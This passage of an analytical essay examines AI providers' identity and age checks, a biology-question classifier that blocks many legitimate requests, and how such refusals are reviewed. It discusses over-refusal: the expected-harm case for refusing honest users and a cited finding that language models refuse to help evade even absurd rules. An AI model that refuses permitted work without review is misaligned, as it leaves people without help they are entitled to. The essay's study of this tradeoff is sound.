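The same researcher says Anthropic's programme had accepted them immediately, so a second provider did give a second opinion. But the two opinions weren't fully independent. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* confirms that OpenAI also uses Persona for this programme, so if Persona wrongly rejected someone's passport, both companies might turn that person away.

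Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days and publishes its grounds for refusal. Some of these grounds, such as the legal environment in the applicant's country, are unrelated to the applicant's honesty. Its programme page describes no appeal against a refusal. People whose ID check fails can retry and then ask for help through a form. Fintable (2026) published a letter in which Anthropic offers an approved customer a form for reporting false positives. Approved users therefore have a clearer way to complain about a wrong block than applicants have for a wrong refusal.

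Age checks can have worse consequences for Claude users than for ChatGPT users. OpenAI moves users it identifies as minors to the teen version of ChatGPT, but Claude is for adults only. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, the company disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor and restores them if the owner passes a check by Yoti. In *Help with age verification*, a post on a forum for blind users of Apple products, Seamus (2026) describes a face check that never recognised a face. The link was due to expire after 28 days, and Seamus expected to lose the account and every chat in it.

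### The safety case for refusing honest people

Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Questions that a classifier flagged went to a model with weaker biological abilities. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that this was the right choice, even though the company knew that many of the flags would be wrong. Its tests had shown that Fable 5 could give someone building a biological weapon significant help that they couldn't get elsewhere. Such a person can also make the work look like ordinary research, since some vaccine makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

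This argument is strongest when helping an attacker is far worse than blocking a legitimate question. If it is a million times as bad, blocking makes sense whenever the chance that the question comes from an attacker is above about one in a million, even though nearly every flag could be wrong. Sending blocked questions to a weaker model strengthens the argument, because a student who asks about viruses still gets an answer.

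But with the same relative harms, blocking does more damage than it prevents if only one flagged question in ten million comes from an attacker. The rule also assumes that a block works. If half of all attackers can get round it, the chance that a flagged question comes from an attacker must be twice as high to justify blocking. Outsiders know neither this chance nor the harms, which include delays in researchers' development of treatments.

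The argument can justify many wrong refusals, but it is a much weaker reason not to review a refusal, because a careful review of one application doesn't help an attacker. Explaining every check might help impostors pass, but a reviewer can reconsider a case without explaining the checks.

### Would better models solve the problem?

Better classifiers help a great deal. In August 2026, Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier, which then blocked about 85% fewer biology questions in the company's tests. Some of the earlier blocks were correct, so this figure isn't the change in the false positive rate. Before retraining the classifier, the company rewrote the rules it applies, with advice from experts on which uses were harmless, because a better model could not follow the rules until people had decided what they were.

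A university rule against "substantial" AI help has the same problem. A more capable model can estimate more accurately how much of an essay AI wrote, but someone still has to decide how much counts as substantial.

More capable models also can't make up for missing evidence. A vaccine researcher and an attacker can type the same question, and no model can tell them apart from the question alone. But a better model could gather more evidence, at almost no cost to the institution, by questioning a student about her essay for half an hour, reading all her drafts or comparing a scientist's request with her published work. That would be a real improvement over scoring prose style, and it could make thorough checks affordable for everyone. However, liars will have good models too, and can use them to produce convincing drafts and research plans.

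Greater accuracy may also lead institutions to run more checks. If the false positive rate falls from 1% to 0.1% but an employer runs 20 times as many checks, it will wrongly flag twice as many people. An accused person needs a hearing from someone who can change the result. An AI system might give her one faster than an overworked committee would, but if it uses the model that flagged her, it will probably repeat the mistake. *Flow-by-Flow* adds that when a person is accountable for the decision, somebody still has to check the AI's verification.

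### For and against

The best argument for AI oversight is that human oversight is often bad. Polygraph interpreters who read the same charts differed widely in how many innocent people they would have judged guilty. A classifier with a fixed threshold treats identical cases identically. It can check everyone, including people no official would think to suspect, and researchers can measure its errors on thousands of old cases, which they can't do with a manager's hunch. It may also be less biased than the person it replaces, but this needs testing each time. When Amsterdam corrected its welfare model's bias against foreigners, the live version was biased against Dutch applicants.

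Applying a model consistently is worth less if the choice of model was arbitrary. Developers can often train several models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. An institution that picks one of them can't give Maria a good reason for not picking one that would have cleared her. If a whole sector picks the same one, the result is what *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), borrowing a term from Creel and Hellman, calls an "algorithmic leviathan". Switching between models at random would spread the mistakes across different people, but the same paper cites evidence that people strongly dislike deliberate randomness in such decisions.

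Critics can also object that complete enforcement is bad even when it is accurate. A clerk, for example, may accept a late form from someone who was in hospital. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help people evade rules even when the rules are unjust or absurd. A model that judged compliance the same way would enforce every bad rule against everybody, and officials would have less reason to notice which rules are bad.

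Much of the disagreement is about whether the data contain the relevant fact and whether the accused can get a mistake corrected before it hurts them. The case for automation is strong if an office compares the earnings people declare with a weekly payroll, gives them a month to reply and keeps paying them in the meantime. A human clerk would probably do worse. An employer who dismisses people because their mouse movements look dishonest has a weak case, and even a tenfold improvement in accuracy wouldn't change that much, because mouse movements still don't record whether anyone was working.

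AI providers are a harder case. They can't observe what a user intends, but missing one malicious user could be catastrophic, so they have a better reason than most institutions to act on weak evidence. They also have a reason to want monoculture. If Anthropic and OpenAI shared a list of refused users, an attacker caught by one company couldn't go to the other, but neither could an honest researcher refused by mistake.
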